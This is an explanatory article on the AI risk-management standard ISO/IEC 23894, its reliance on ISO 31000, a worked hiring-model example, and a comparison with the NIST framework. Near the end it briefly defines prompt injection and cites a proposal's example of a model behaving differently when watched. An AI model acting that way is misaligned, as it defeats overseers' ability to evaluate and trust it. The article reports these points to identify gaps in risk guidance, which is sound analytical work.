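# ISO/IEC 23894:2023, the guidance standard on AI risk management, and its relation to ISO 31000

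## What is ISO/IEC 23894, and what does it take from ISO 31000?

ISO/IEC 23894:2023 is an international standard that offers organisations guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Its full title is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*. The 26-page standard was published in February 2023, and its scope covers organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use products, systems and services containing AI. Most of its method comes from ISO 31000:2018, *Risk management — Guidelines*, an older standard that covers any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 supplements ISO 31000, so a reader needs both.

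The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes ISO/IEC 23894 jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology. The standard was written by SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee on information technology. Drafts pass through fixed stages, which ISO (2026) describes in its monthly bulletin. A committee draft circulates among the committee's members until they reach consensus. The draft international standard that follows needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote.

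### Guidance and requirements

Organisations cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 23894 because SC 42 wrote it as guidance. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet before it can claim to conform, while "should" marks a recommendation. A certification body looks for evidence that an organisation meets each "shall" requirement, and issues a certificate if it does. ISO/IEC 23894 uses "should", so it contains no requirements for an auditor to check. ISO states that organisations cannot use the parent standard, ISO 31000, for certification either, although they can measure their own practice against it and draw on it when planning audits.

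ISO 31000, like ISO/IEC 23894, consists of recommendations, so ISO/IEC 23894 takes no requirements from it. The clause on normative references in ISO/IEC 23894 can suggest otherwise, because it uses a stock phrase that introduces ISO 31000 as a document whose content, in whole or in part, "constitutes requirements of this document".

The certifiable standard in the family is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems: the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its AI work. SC 42 also wrote this standard. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), dates from September 2023, seven months after ISO/IEC 23894 appeared, and the finished standard followed in December. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess and treat its AI risks but leaves the choice of method largely open, and ISO/IEC 23894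 supplies a method. A company can follow ISO/IEC 23894 while working towards an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the auditor will judge the result against ISO/IEC 42001 alone.

### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect, in ISO's notes to the definition, is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. The other terms build on this one:

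- A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else.
- A consequence is the outcome of an event that affects objectives.
- Likelihood is the chance of something happening, whether someone has measured it or only judged it.
- A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, and the notes add that it may not work as intended.

All of these terms lead back to objectives, and in practice the objectives are those of the organisation doing the managing.

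People who work on product safety use the word "risk" differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises drafters of safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same wording. Risk in this sense covers only harm, and the definition does not mention objectives.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to sort emergency patients, aiming to shorten waits. In the ISO 31000 sense, the hospital's uncertainty about how far waits will fall is a risk, and that includes the possibility that they fall much more than expected. In the product-safety sense, the risk is the chance that the system sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue, combined with how severely that patient is harmed. The ISO 31000 definition can also cover this harm, but only because it affects an objective, such as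 patient safety or staying within the law. How much weight the harm gets depends on which objectives the hospital has set and how it ranks them.

SC 42 knew of the problem. A note in clause 4 of ISO/IEC 23894 states that ISO 31000 and related standards count deviations in both directions, while some other standards count only negative outcomes, "for example, safety-related concerns". It adds that this difference "can often cause confusion" for people setting up a risk management process. Deussen (2022), the standard's editor, also raised the matter publicly in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, a talk given about two months before publication. The talk presented the definitions of risk as a spectrum, under the question "What is at risk?"

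The note does not explain how to translate between the two senses. ISO/IEC 23894 does not define risk itself, but Clause 3 adopts the terms of ISO 31000, ISO's risk vocabulary (Guide 73) and ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terminology. "Risk" therefore has its ISO 31000 meaning throughout, and a safety engineer who reads the text with the other definition in mind will misread it.

### How one text sits on the other

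The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 is 16 pages long and has three main parts. Clause 4 sets out eight principles: risk management should be integrated into the organisation's activities, structured and comprehensive, customised, inclusive of stakeholders, dynamic, based on the best available information, attentive to human and cultural factors, and continually improved. Clause 5 describes a framework for making risk management part of how an organisation runs. The framework begins with leadership and commitment and continues through integration, design, implementation, evaluation and improvement. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies for overseeing that work. Clause 6 describes the risk management process, a cycle of setting criteria, assessing risks, treating them and monitoring the results.

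SC 42 kept this structure and its numbering. Clause 5.4.3, for example, covers assigning roles and responsibilities in both standards. Under each heading, the drafters state that the corresponding ISO 31000 guidance applies, and sometimes add guidance specific to AI. Clause 5 of the AI standard, which CEN/CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024) reproduces word for word as a European edition, has twelve sub-clauses with their own text. Eight of these each consist of a single sentence referring the reader to ISO 31000, including the ones on allocating resources, implementation, evaluation and improvement.

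The other four add more. In 5.4.3, for example, SC 42 adds that top management should identify individuals with the authority to address AI risks, and others with responsibility for setting up and monitoring the processes for doing so. Subclause 5.4.1, on understanding the organisation and its context, has two tables that set the generic factors from ISO 31000 beside AI-specific ones. Where ISO 31000 lists contractual relationships, SC 42 adds the ownership of training and test data provided by third parties, and the chance that a system that keeps learning will stop meeting a contractual guarantee. One row, which has no counterpart in ISO 31000, suggests that an organisation replacing an existing system with an AI system can compare the risks and benefits of the two.

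The arrangement suits an organisation that already manages risk using ISO 31000, because staff can compare the two documents clause by clause and see what AI changes. It is awkward for newcomers, because ISO/IEC 23894 repeatedly refers to ISO 31000, which ISO sells separately for 135 Swiss francs on top of the 155 francs for the AI standard. The introduction to ISO/IEC 23894 also appears to contain a drafting error. It places the AI-specific aspects of the framework in clause 5 of ISO 31000, which is deliberately not specific to any sector or technology, when they are in clause 5 of ISO/IEC 23894.

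### The eight principles applied to AI

Table 1 of ISO/IEC 23894 lists the eight principles, repeats the ISO 31000 description of each, and gives the implications for AI in a third column. For three of them (integrated, structured and comprehensive, customised), that column reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018." The other five entries vary in length and substance.

The longest entry concerns inclusiveness. ISO 31000 calls for the timely involvement of stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe themselves affected. SC 42 adds that AI can have far-reaching effects and bring in new stakeholders, so the organisation should seek dialogue with diverse groups inside and outside it. The entry then lists areas where outsiders have knowledge the organisation may lack. They can spot risks in how the organisation collects and uses data, including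 cases where the people in the data are outliers. They can help decide what transparency should achieve and how to report to different audiences, such as regulators or business owners. Where a system makes automated decisions, they can give views on where human oversight is needed, on criteria for fairness, and on what counts as bias.

On dynamism, SC 42 argues that AI needs closer monitoring than most technology because some systems keep learning and so change by themselves after release. Customers' expectations are also high and can shift as fast as the systems do, and the law keeps changing. SC 42 therefore advises organisations to set up structures for noticing new risks, uses and actors. It also suggests linking this work with existing management systems for quality, safety or the environment, to understand risks "to the organization, individuals and societies".

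Risk assessment usually relies on past experience, which is scarce for a new technology. The entry on best available information, given in full in the CEN/CENELEC edition, addresses this problem. It says that developers should keep track of the further uses others make of their systems, and that users can keep records of use over a system's whole lifetime. The entry acknowledges that intellectual property, contracts or market conditions may prevent a developer from seeing what customers do. The developer should then record the restriction as part of the risk process and revisit it when business conditions change. This advice is among the more usable in the table because it gives developers a way to handle missing information.

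In ISO 31000, the principle on human and cultural factors is that human behaviour and culture affect how well an organisation manages risk. SC 42's addition to it is about how AI affects people. It advises organisations to focus on how their AI systems interact with existing patterns in society, and on the consequences for human rights in general and for matters such as fair treatment, privacy, free speech, people's safety and security, jobs and the environment. Nothing in the ISO 31000 principle corresponds to that list, and this addition goes further beyond ISO 31000 than any other in Table 1.

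ISO/IEC 23894 makes a modest addition to ISO 31000's guidance on continual improvement. It recommends that organisations feed newly discovered risks back into their risk management process, watch the wider AI field for successes and failures, and keep up with research.

### From draft to publication

The standard took three years and eight months to write. According to the copy of ISO's project record in Longterm Wiki's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, the project was approved on 6 June 2019 and the committee draft was registered on 1 June 2020. The draft international standard became public in January 2022, when the British standards body, BSI, issued it for comment as *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Risk management* (2022). The final standard was published in February 2023, with the title changed from "Risk management" to "Guidance on risk management".

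The scope also changed between the draft and the published standard. The draft gave guidelines "on managing risk faced by organizations during the development and application" of AI techniques and systems, according to *Information technology*, the draft's entry at DS, the Danish standards body. The published version gives guidance on how organisations can manage "risk specifically related to AI".

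| | Draft, 2022 | Published standard, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in question | Risk that organisations face | Risk specifically related to AI |
| Setting | Development and application of AI techniques and systems | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use products, systems and services with AI |
| Form | "Guidelines" | "Guidance" |

The draft scope repeated the opening words of ISO 31000's scope, "guidelines on managing risk faced by organizations", and added AI at the end. The published scope identifies the risk by its source instead of by who bears it, so its wording leaves room for risks to people outside the organisation.

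The body of the text changed less than the scope line might suggest. Clause 4 of the published standard still starts from the needs of the organisation, and clause 6.1 still advises organisations to identify "the AI risks to which they are exposed". This is one reason critics think the standard neglects harm to people. The definition of risk also stayed the same because it comes from ISO 31000.

### The revision of ISO 31000

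ISO 31000 is under revision, but the 2018 edition remains current until a third edition replaces it. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition at a routine review in 2023. Its technical committee on risk management, TC 262, then opened a revision on 11 October 2024, according to *Risk management*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. Consultation on a committee draft ran from 7 January to 1 March 2026, and ISO still listed the project at that stage in June 2026. The next steps are a draft international standard and a vote by the national bodies.

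In March 2026, ISO/IEC 23894 was at stage 60.60, ISO's code for a published standard, and its first routine review is due by 2028. It cites ISO 31000 by year, and under its clause on references, "only the edition cited applies" for dated references. A third edition of ISO 31000 will therefore not automatically apply to the AI standard. Unless SC 42 revises ISO/IEC 23894, it will then refer organisations to a superseded edition.

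The clause numbers of the two standards may also stop matching. When TC 262 replaced the 2009 edition of ISO 31000, it moved the principles from clause 3 to clause 4, the framework from 4 to 5 and the process from 5 to 6. After another such shift, every cross-reference in ISO/IEC 23894 would be correct only for the 2018 edition. SC 42 should learn of any such change in advance, because ISO lists the two committees as formal liaison partners with access to each other's documents.

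## What does the standard tell an organisation to do?

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 23894 decides who is responsible for AI risk and what resources they get (clause 5). It also takes each AI system through a repeating process, from setting criteria to keeping records (clause 6). Two of the three annexes are checklists, and the third maps the process to a system's life cycle. Free English samples stop in clause 6.3.3, but the full text is online in Azerbaijani as AZSTAND's *İnformasiya texnologiyaları* (2024). This version is apparently a draft, and Azerbaijan's standards institute describes it as identical to the international edition.

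The steps below use an invented example. A firm receives 10,000 job applications a year, and a model rejects the ones it rates weakest before any recruiter reads them. The applicants include 500 qualified older people. The model wrongly rejects 60 of them, or 12%, compared with 6% of other qualified applicants. At the 6% rate, it would have wrongly rejected 30 older applicants, so the higher rate adds 30 wrongful rejections a year.

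### Setting up

Clause 5 begins by making the governing body responsible for setting the organisation's objectives and its risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to take, and management responsible for identifying, assessing and treating risks. The standard's AI-specific advice on leadership is mostly about communication. Top management should think about how it explains its AI risk policies to stakeholders, and consider publishing a statement of commitment. The stated aim is to increase stakeholders' confidence, though such a statement does not reduce any risk by itself.

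Top management should also know what specialised resources AI risk management needs, and provide them. The advice on roles is more concrete. In the example, the head of recruitment could have authority to switch the model off, and a named analyst could be responsible for monitoring it.

The organisation then describes its context, using the two tables in 5.4.1. For the external context, the standard adds AI law, ethical guidelines, sector-specific guidance, technical trends and social science findings on the effects of deploying AI to the factors in ISO 31000. The recruiting firm would list age discrimination law here.

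Table 3, on the internal context, is more useful because it covers how AI changes the organisation itself. Staff can lose skills as an AI system increasingly supports their decisions. Ready-made tools and libraries let teams build systems whose limits they do not fully understand. Stakeholders need to learn how the systems fail. The firm might note that its recruiters will get less practice at judging weak applications, which matters if they have to take over from the model.

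The CEN/CENELEC text shows that SC 42 has no AI guidance on three of the table's rows: mission and values, governance and structure, and strategy and objectives. The row on contracts largely repeats the one on internal stakeholders and contains nothing about contracts, which looks like an editing mistake.

### Scope, context and criteria

Clause 6 follows the ISO 31000 process. Under the standard, an organisation should run this process at several levels, from strategy down to single projects. The standard gives most weight to the project level because some AI technologies are complex, opaque and unpredictable. Project teams should pass lessons and unresolved problems to the levels above.

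The first AI-specific task is to make an inventory. The organisation should identify and document where it develops or uses AI systems, and include this inventory in its risk process. ISO 31000 has no equivalent task. Starting with the inventory is sensible because a company cannot assess a screening model if it doesn't know that its recruitment department bought one. The scope should also include the purpose of each system and the responsibilities of each level of the organisation.

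ISO/IEC 23894 lists the parties an organisation should consider when establishing the context for risk management: the organisation itself, customers and partners, suppliers, end users, regulators, civil society organisations, individuals, affected communities and society at large. The organisation should ask whether a system could harm people, deny them essential services, infringe their human rights or damage the environment. The standard refers to ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility, as a framework for these questions. Its advice on communication repeats the point from Table 1 that AI can bring in new stakeholders.

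Next come the risk criteria, the terms on which the organisation will later judge whether a risk is acceptable. ISO 31000 lists seven factors to consider when setting them. SC 42 adds nothing on two of these, time-related factors and combinations of risks. On the others, its advice comes to four points:

- The organisation should take reasonable steps to understand uncertainty in every part of the system, including the data, the software, the mathematical models and the people who collect and label data.
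- It should regularly check that its measurement methods still work, because AI changes quickly.
- It should determine the level of risk in a consistent way that reflects the system's possible effects on different AI-related objectives.
- It should set its appetite for AI risk with its own knowledge of AI in mind, and its ability to deal with problems when they occur.

The recruiting firm has to set its own limit, and might decide that the wrongful-rejection rate for any age group can be at most two percentage points higher than the rate for other qualified applicants.

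Annex A lists the AI-related objectives that these criteria should reflect. There are eleven, and SC 42 presents them as a starting list.

| Objective (Annex A) | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accountability | The organisation answers for its decisions and can trace them, including those it has handed to an AI system |
| AI expertise | Specialists from several disciplines specify and build the system, and users know enough to spot and override errors |
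| Training and test data | The data are relevant, varied and plentiful enough for the task |
| Environmental impact | Benefits such as cleaner gas turbines count, and so does the electricity that training consumes |
| Fairness | Automated decisions do not treat people or groups unfairly |
| Maintainability | The organisation can correct or adapt a system that learned from data and has no written rules to edit |
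| Privacy | People keep control of their data, including sensitive facts that a system could infer |
| Robustness | The system keeps performing with invalid inputs or in difficult conditions |
| Safety | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Security | The system withstands data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model theft as well as ordinary attacks |
| Transparency and explainability | Stakeholders get suitable information, and people can understand how the system reached a result |

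For the recruiting firm, fairness is the main objective at stake. SC 42's entry on fairness lists possible causes of unfairness: unbalanced datasets, bias in the function the model optimises, human bias in training data or feedback, and the choice of where to use the system.

### Identifying risks

ISO 31000 covers risk identification in one sub-clause. ISO/IEC 23894 refers to that sub-clause and adds five steps, which are its largest addition to the process in clause 6.

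The organisation first identifies assets and their value, in three groups. Its own assets include data, models, AI systems, its reputation and the trust people place in it. Individuals' assets include personal data, health, safety and privacy. The assets of communities and societies include the environment, shared beliefs and access to education. According to a note, the term "asset" has no legal implications here. The recruiting firm would name two assets, its reputation and the qualified applicants' fair chance of a job. SC 42's examples don't include a fair chance of a job, but the list is not exhaustive.

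The second step is to find the risk sources. SC 42 suggests ten places to look, including staff, procedures, data, the system's configuration, the environment in which it runs and dependence on outside parties. Annex B describes seven sources typical of AI. According to AZSTAND, SC 42 does not consider this list complete but thinks it is a useful starting point for organisations doing their first AI risk assessment.

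| Risk source (Annex B) | How it gives rise to risk |
|---|---|
| Complex environment | Developers cannot foresee every situation, as in autonomous driving |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Nobody can tell why the system decides as it does, which hampers testing and trust; too much disclosure can expose private data or trade secrets |
| Level of automation | Decisions can affect people's safety or fair treatment, and a handover to a human may come too quickly or find that person inattentive |
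| Machine learning | Data can be poor, unrepresentative, unlawfully obtained or tampered with; a system that keeps learning can drift from its intended behaviour |
| Hardware | Components fail, radiation flips memory states, networks slow down, or a model moves to a less capable machine |
| Life cycle | Design, testing, deployment, maintenance, reuse or retirement goes wrong |
| Technology readiness | Immature technology brings unknown risks, while mature technology can bring complacency |

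Two of these apply to the recruiting firm. Its model learned from past hiring decisions that included few older people, so the data do not represent the applicants. The level of automation is also high, because no recruiter looks at rejected applications.

Third, the organisation identifies events that could happen. ISO/IEC 23894 lists a dozen kinds of evidence it can use, including scientific papers, incident reports about similar systems, field trials, usability studies, expert interviews and simulations. In the firm's case, the event is that the model rejects a qualified older applicant and nobody notices.

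In the fourth step, the organisation should document its existing controls and consider how well they work, especially how they can fail. The firm might have an appeals address for rejected applicants, but this is a weak control because people who do not know that a model misjudged them have little reason to appeal.

Finally, the organisation should identify the consequences for itself, individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends looking closely at whether the people who benefit from a system are also the ones it harms. In the example, the firm benefits by saving recruiters' time, while older applicants lose interviews. The firm also loses good candidates and may face fines or lawsuits, both of which the standard lists as consequences for organisations. The list also includes the time an investigation takes. The standard acknowledges that an organisation may be unable to work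 out each effect on individuals and society precisely, and suggests considering how critical the effects are overall.

### Analysis and evaluation

In the analysis, the organisation estimates how serious and how likely the consequences are. SC 42's main addition is to separate the assessments of impact on the business, on individuals and on society, which a single score could conflate.

When analysing impact on individuals, the organisation should consider the types of personal data involved, the effects of bias, people's fundamental rights and safety, and any measures that protect them. For society, it should consider how far the system reaches into different populations and whether it strengthens or weakens existing patterns of harm. Government use, for example, may have more impact than private use. Missing 30 candidates among 10,000 applications could have little impact on the firm's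 business, but each of the 30 loses a chance of a job, and at the level of society the model adds to a disadvantage that older workers already face.

Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation can express likelihood in words or numbers, but it should calculate probabilities only where this is possible and helps it decide which risks to treat. A calculation with a large margin of error can mislead. This advice goes further than ISO 31000. The recruiting firm can measure how often its model wrongly rejects applicants, but recruiters have to read a sample of the rejected applications to do so, because the model's records do not show which rejections were wrong.

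In risk evaluation, the organisation compares the results of its risk analysis with its criteria. ISO/IEC 23894 adds nothing to ISO 31000 on this step. The firm's gap is six percentage points and its limit is two, so the firm has to act.

### Treatment, monitoring and records

The treatment options also come from ISO 31000. An organisation can avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity, take more risk to pursue an opportunity, remove the risk source, change the likelihood, change the consequences, share the risk through contracts or insurance, or retain it by informed decision. ISO/IEC 23894 adds that if no option reduces the negative consequences enough, the organisation should weigh the remaining risk against the benefits.

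The firm could remove part of the source by retraining the model on more representative data and leaving out clues to age, such as graduation year. It could also lower the level of automation by having a recruiter read every application that falls just below the cut-off. If the rate for older applicants then falls to 8% while the rate for others stays at 6%, ten extra wrongful rejections a year remain. The gap then just meets the limit, so the firm can retain the remaining risk if it records the decision and the reasons. It should also check that each measure works and record the result.

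The clause on monitoring and review only refers the reader to ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 23894 gives its own monitoring advice one clause later, under recording and reporting, where a reader could easily miss it. The organisation should have a system to collect and verify information about its product during and after its introduction, and should follow public information about similar systems on the market. It should then check whether this information reveals a new risk or shows that a risk it had accepted is no longer acceptable. If so, it should review its earlier assessments and controls.

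The rate of wrongful rejection measured in a single quarter can vary widely by chance. The firm sees about 125 qualified older applicants a quarter. Even if the true rate is 8%, the observed rate will often fall anywhere between about 3% and 13%, and over a full year of 500 applicants between about 6% and 10%. If the firm reacted to each quarter's figure, it would keep changing a model that had not got worse, or miss one that had. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends checking measurement methods but gives no advice on sample sizes, so the firm has to write its own rule, such as judging the gap on a rolling two-year figure.

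The records should let a reader trace each risk through the whole process. Besides the results of the earlier steps, they should include at least a description of the system, its intended use and how far it met its objectives, as well as the assessment's method, terms of reference and date, who carried it out, and whether the organisation has released it.

### The life cycle

Annex C is a table that maps the risk management process to the stages of an AI system's life cycle: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement or replacement. The table is an example, and an organisation can draw up its own.

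At inception, the governing body examines whether the system's purpose fits the organisation's values, and the project team adapts the general risk criteria, identifies risk sources and drafts a treatment plan. During development and testing, the team repeats the assessment and keeps treating risks until the results meet the criteria. If the configuration changes at deployment, the team adjusts the criteria and plans. During operation, feedback can lead to further adjustments. At re-evaluation, the organisation examines the purpose again, for instance if the recruiting firm starts using its model for a different kind of job. Retirement starts a new risk process because an organisation can lose knowledge along with the system. For instance, recruiters may be bad at judging weak applications after five years of not doing it.

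The table also has a row for the organisation as a whole. The organisation uses lessons from its projects to build shared catalogues of criteria, risk sources, treatments and monitoring techniques, so its second AI project should take less work than its first.

### What the text leaves to the user

ISO/IEC 23894 sets no thresholds, tests or metrics. Its annex entry on fairness explains where unfairness comes from but not how to measure it, and refers readers to a technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027. The standard describes how to characterise the robustness of neural networks as still an open research question. The recruiting firm chose a limit of two percentage points. If it had chosen ten, the original gap of six would have been acceptable, and the firm could have followed every step and left the model unchanged. The result therefore depends heavily on a number the organisation picks,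 though guidance for every sector can hardly set one limit for all of them.

The catalogues are also dated, because SC 42 wrote them before general-purpose models came into wide use. In April 2024 SAC, China's national standards body, proposed a separate document on generative AI. The proposal, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), keeps the process of ISO/IEC 23894 but argues that the standard has no objectives or risk sources for generative AI and too little detail on consequences and likelihood. SAC was promoting its own project, but the annexes support its criticism. They cover data poisoning and model theft, but have no entry for false statements in generated text or for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads.

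SAC's second complaint is that existing ISO standards do not settle who should deal with which risk. This matters when a company builds on somebody else's model. If the recruiting firm's screening tool ran on a bought-in general-purpose model, the firm could not retrain it on better data or inspect the data it learned from. ISO/IEC 23894 lists dependence on outside parties as a possible source of risk, but has no scheme for dividing the work between supplier and user. The proposal set January 2027 as the target for publication.

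A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), gives organisations more help with the individual and societal assessments in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 23894. It provides guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems, and ISO presents it as a complement to ISO/IEC 23894 that focuses on effects on people and society.

The 2023 text is least suited to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting in other software. Annex B's discussion of automation is mainly about decisions and handing control back to a person in time, but an agent can take many steps before anyone looks, using its user's accounts and permissions. Even SAC's proposal mentions agents only in passing, although its outline lists "uncontrollable model autonomy" as something to avoid and gives the example of a model that behaves differently when people are watching. An organisation that uses agents can still follow the steps of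 clause 6, but it will have to add the agents' permissions and the actions they can take without approval to its own list of risk sources.

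## How does it differ from the NIST framework, and does it neglect harm to people?

The best-known alternative to ISO/IEC 23894 is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023, shortly before the ISO/IEC standard came out. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector, so it has much the same readers as ISO/IEC 23894. Organisations cannot get a certificate for following either text.

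### The four functions

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers the whole organisation, and the other three can be applied to one AI system at a time. The functions contain 19 categories, which NIST splits into short statements of what should be true once the work is done, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

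The invented recruiting firm could use the functions like this. Under Govern, it would train its staff, name the people responsible and keep an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, it would write down what the screening model is for, which laws apply and whom the model could affect, and then make a first decision on whether to use a model at all. Under Measure, it would choose metrics, test the model for qualities such as fairness, and track the results. Under Manage, it would rank the risks, respond to them and plan how to recover from failures.

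NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and Map, but they can take the functions in any order once they have a governance structure.

### Where the two texts meet

NIST issued a draft crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 on the day it released the framework. A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one document to the parts of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* attributes the revised version of August 2025 to INCITS/AI, the US committee on AI standards. NIST hosts the crosswalk on its website but does not endorse the ISO/IEC standard or imply that either text fully covers the other. The table below condenses the crosswalk.

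| NIST function | What it should achieve | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | A culture of risk management | Leadership, integration, design and evaluation of the framework (most of clause 5); general advice on the process (6.1) |
| Map | Staff know the context and have identified the risks that come with it | The organisation's context (5.4.1); scope, context and criteria (6.3); most of risk identification (6.4.2); risk analysis (6.4.3); records (6.7) |
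| Measure | Staff assess, analyse or track those risks | Improvement (5.7); criteria (6.3.4); existing controls (6.4.2.5); consequences and likelihood (6.4.3); evaluation (6.4.4); monitoring (6.6); records (6.7) |
| Manage | The organisation ranks risks by projected impact and acts on them | Implementation, evaluation and improvement (5.5 to 5.7); treatment (6.5); monitoring (6.6); records (6.7) |

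The two texts cover similar topics but organize them differently. Record-keeping is one clause in ISO/IEC 23894 but falls under three NIST functions, and the assessment of consequences falls under two.

INCITS/AI names one clause, 6.2 on communication and consultation, as having no match in NIST's framework. The gap seems to be in the table more than in the framework, since one of the Govern categories covers engaging with others. Under it, NIST wants organisations to collect and use feedback from people outside the development team about effects on individuals and society. The table also omits clause 4, with its eight principles, and all three annexes, without listing them as unmatched. Annex A contains objectives such as fairness, safety and privacy, which have obvious counterparts in NIST's framework.

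Some headings in ISO/IEC 23894 have almost nothing under them, so a match between headings doesn't show that the content is equal. INCITS/AI matches nine of the standard's sub-clauses to Govern. Five of these (on integration, commitment, resources, communication and evaluation) each consist of one sentence referring the reader to ISO 31000. The draft, NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), marked many such clauses as referring to ISO 31000. The revised table has only a general note about the relationship between the two standards, so a reader can no longer tell from it which matches depend on ISO 31000.

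The crosswalk also matches clauses only to whole functions, so it cannot show whether ISO/IEC 23894 addresses a particular category, such as third-party software. INCITS/AI made a more detailed table for ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on impact assessment. In that table, NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, eight of the 19 categories have no match. A table for ISO/IEC 23894 at the same level of detail might have gaps too.

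Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, objects more broadly to crosswalks between NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, arguing that they obscure differences in legal status, in what each text governs and in what it means by risk. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 do not differ in legal status, since both are voluntary, but they define risk differently.

### Practical differences

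NIST's framework is free, while ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000 together cost 290 Swiss francs. The price matters most to small firms and to outsiders, such as a group representing older workers that wants to check the standard a company claims to follow.

The two texts also differ in who can change them. More than 240 organisations contributed to the NIST framework over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but NIST is a US government agency and takes instructions from that government. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). To comply, NIST would have to rewrite or drop one of the six Govern categories, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. No single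 government can order a change like that to ISO/IEC 23894, because the national bodies have to agree on it.

NIST was still working on this revision in August 2026, according to its website. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), named after the US administration's current term for AI, still listed the framework under its original name after an update on 30 September 2026. Organisations that use the framework are therefore still working with version 1.0, at least part of which is due to change.

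The NIST framework mostly describes outcomes, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 mostly describes a procedure. For example, one NIST outcome is that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerance. ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on how to set risk criteria, such as examining uncertainty in the data and considering how much the organisation knows about AI. NIST puts its suggestions for action in a separate online Playbook. A company with established procedures can use the NIST outcomes to look for gaps, while one starting from nothing will probably get more help from the sequence of steps in ISO/IEC 23894.

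NIST has also been quicker to add material on new technology. Its profiles apply the framework to a particular technology or setting. The profile on generative AI came out in July 2024 and, by Dhiman's count, covers twelve risk areas with more than 200 suggested actions. The comparable ISO/IEC document, which China's standards body proposed, has a target date of January 2027. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject, also announces a profile for critical infrastructure, which was at the concept-note stage in April 2026.

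NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, privacy, transparency and accountability, explainability, and control of harmful bias. Most of these resemble objectives in Annex A of ISO/IEC 23894. Annex A also includes AI expertise, training data, maintainability and environmental impact, which NIST does not list as characteristics.

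NIST treats validity and reliability as a condition for the other characteristics and discusses how the characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, which affects decisions about fairness. NIST also warns that a system can make balanced predictions across groups and still be unfair, for example if disabled people cannot use it.

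### How NIST defines risk

NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It adapts from ISO 31000 the idea that consequences can be positive, negative or both. For negative consequences, it adds a narrower definition, from a US government circular, based on the magnitude and likelihood of harm.

This definition combines the two meanings of risk described earlier, because it includes opportunities, as ISO 31000 does, but does not depend on anyone's objectives, like the product-safety definition. According to NIST, individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet can all suffer harm. Its diagram of example harms groups them into harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant therefore counts as a harm in NIST's framework even if the employer has never made fairness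 an objective.

NIST still lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. It defines risk tolerance as the readiness to bear risk to achieve objectives, and does not prescribe any level. Laws and sector rules can limit the choice. Where no guidelines exist, NIST advises organisations to define a "reasonable" tolerance.

NIST is firmer than ISO/IEC 23894 about unacceptable risks. It says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. Its examples are significant harm that is about to happen, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. ISO/IEC 23894 includes stopping among the treatment options, but where no option reduces the harm enough, it advises weighing the remaining risk against the benefits. NIST also points out that the risk left after treatment directly affects users, other individuals and communities, and it wants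 providers to document that risk.

### The criticism that the standard protects organisations

The main criticism comes from *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The brief, which gives the views of its seven authors and not those of the Commission, says that international standards tend to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations that use AI. It describes "fundamental differences" between managing risks to those objectives and addressing the risks that AI systems pose to individuals. The brief discusses ISO/IEC standards in general and does not name ISO/IEC 23894, but the criticism applies because that standard takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000.

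The strongest form of the argument is about who makes the decisions. An organisation that uses AI usually gets most of the benefit, while other people often bear the harm. The same organisation sets the objectives, decides how much risk to accept and judges the results. Telling it to consider the people who might be harmed may improve its decisions, but those people still have no power to refuse at any point.

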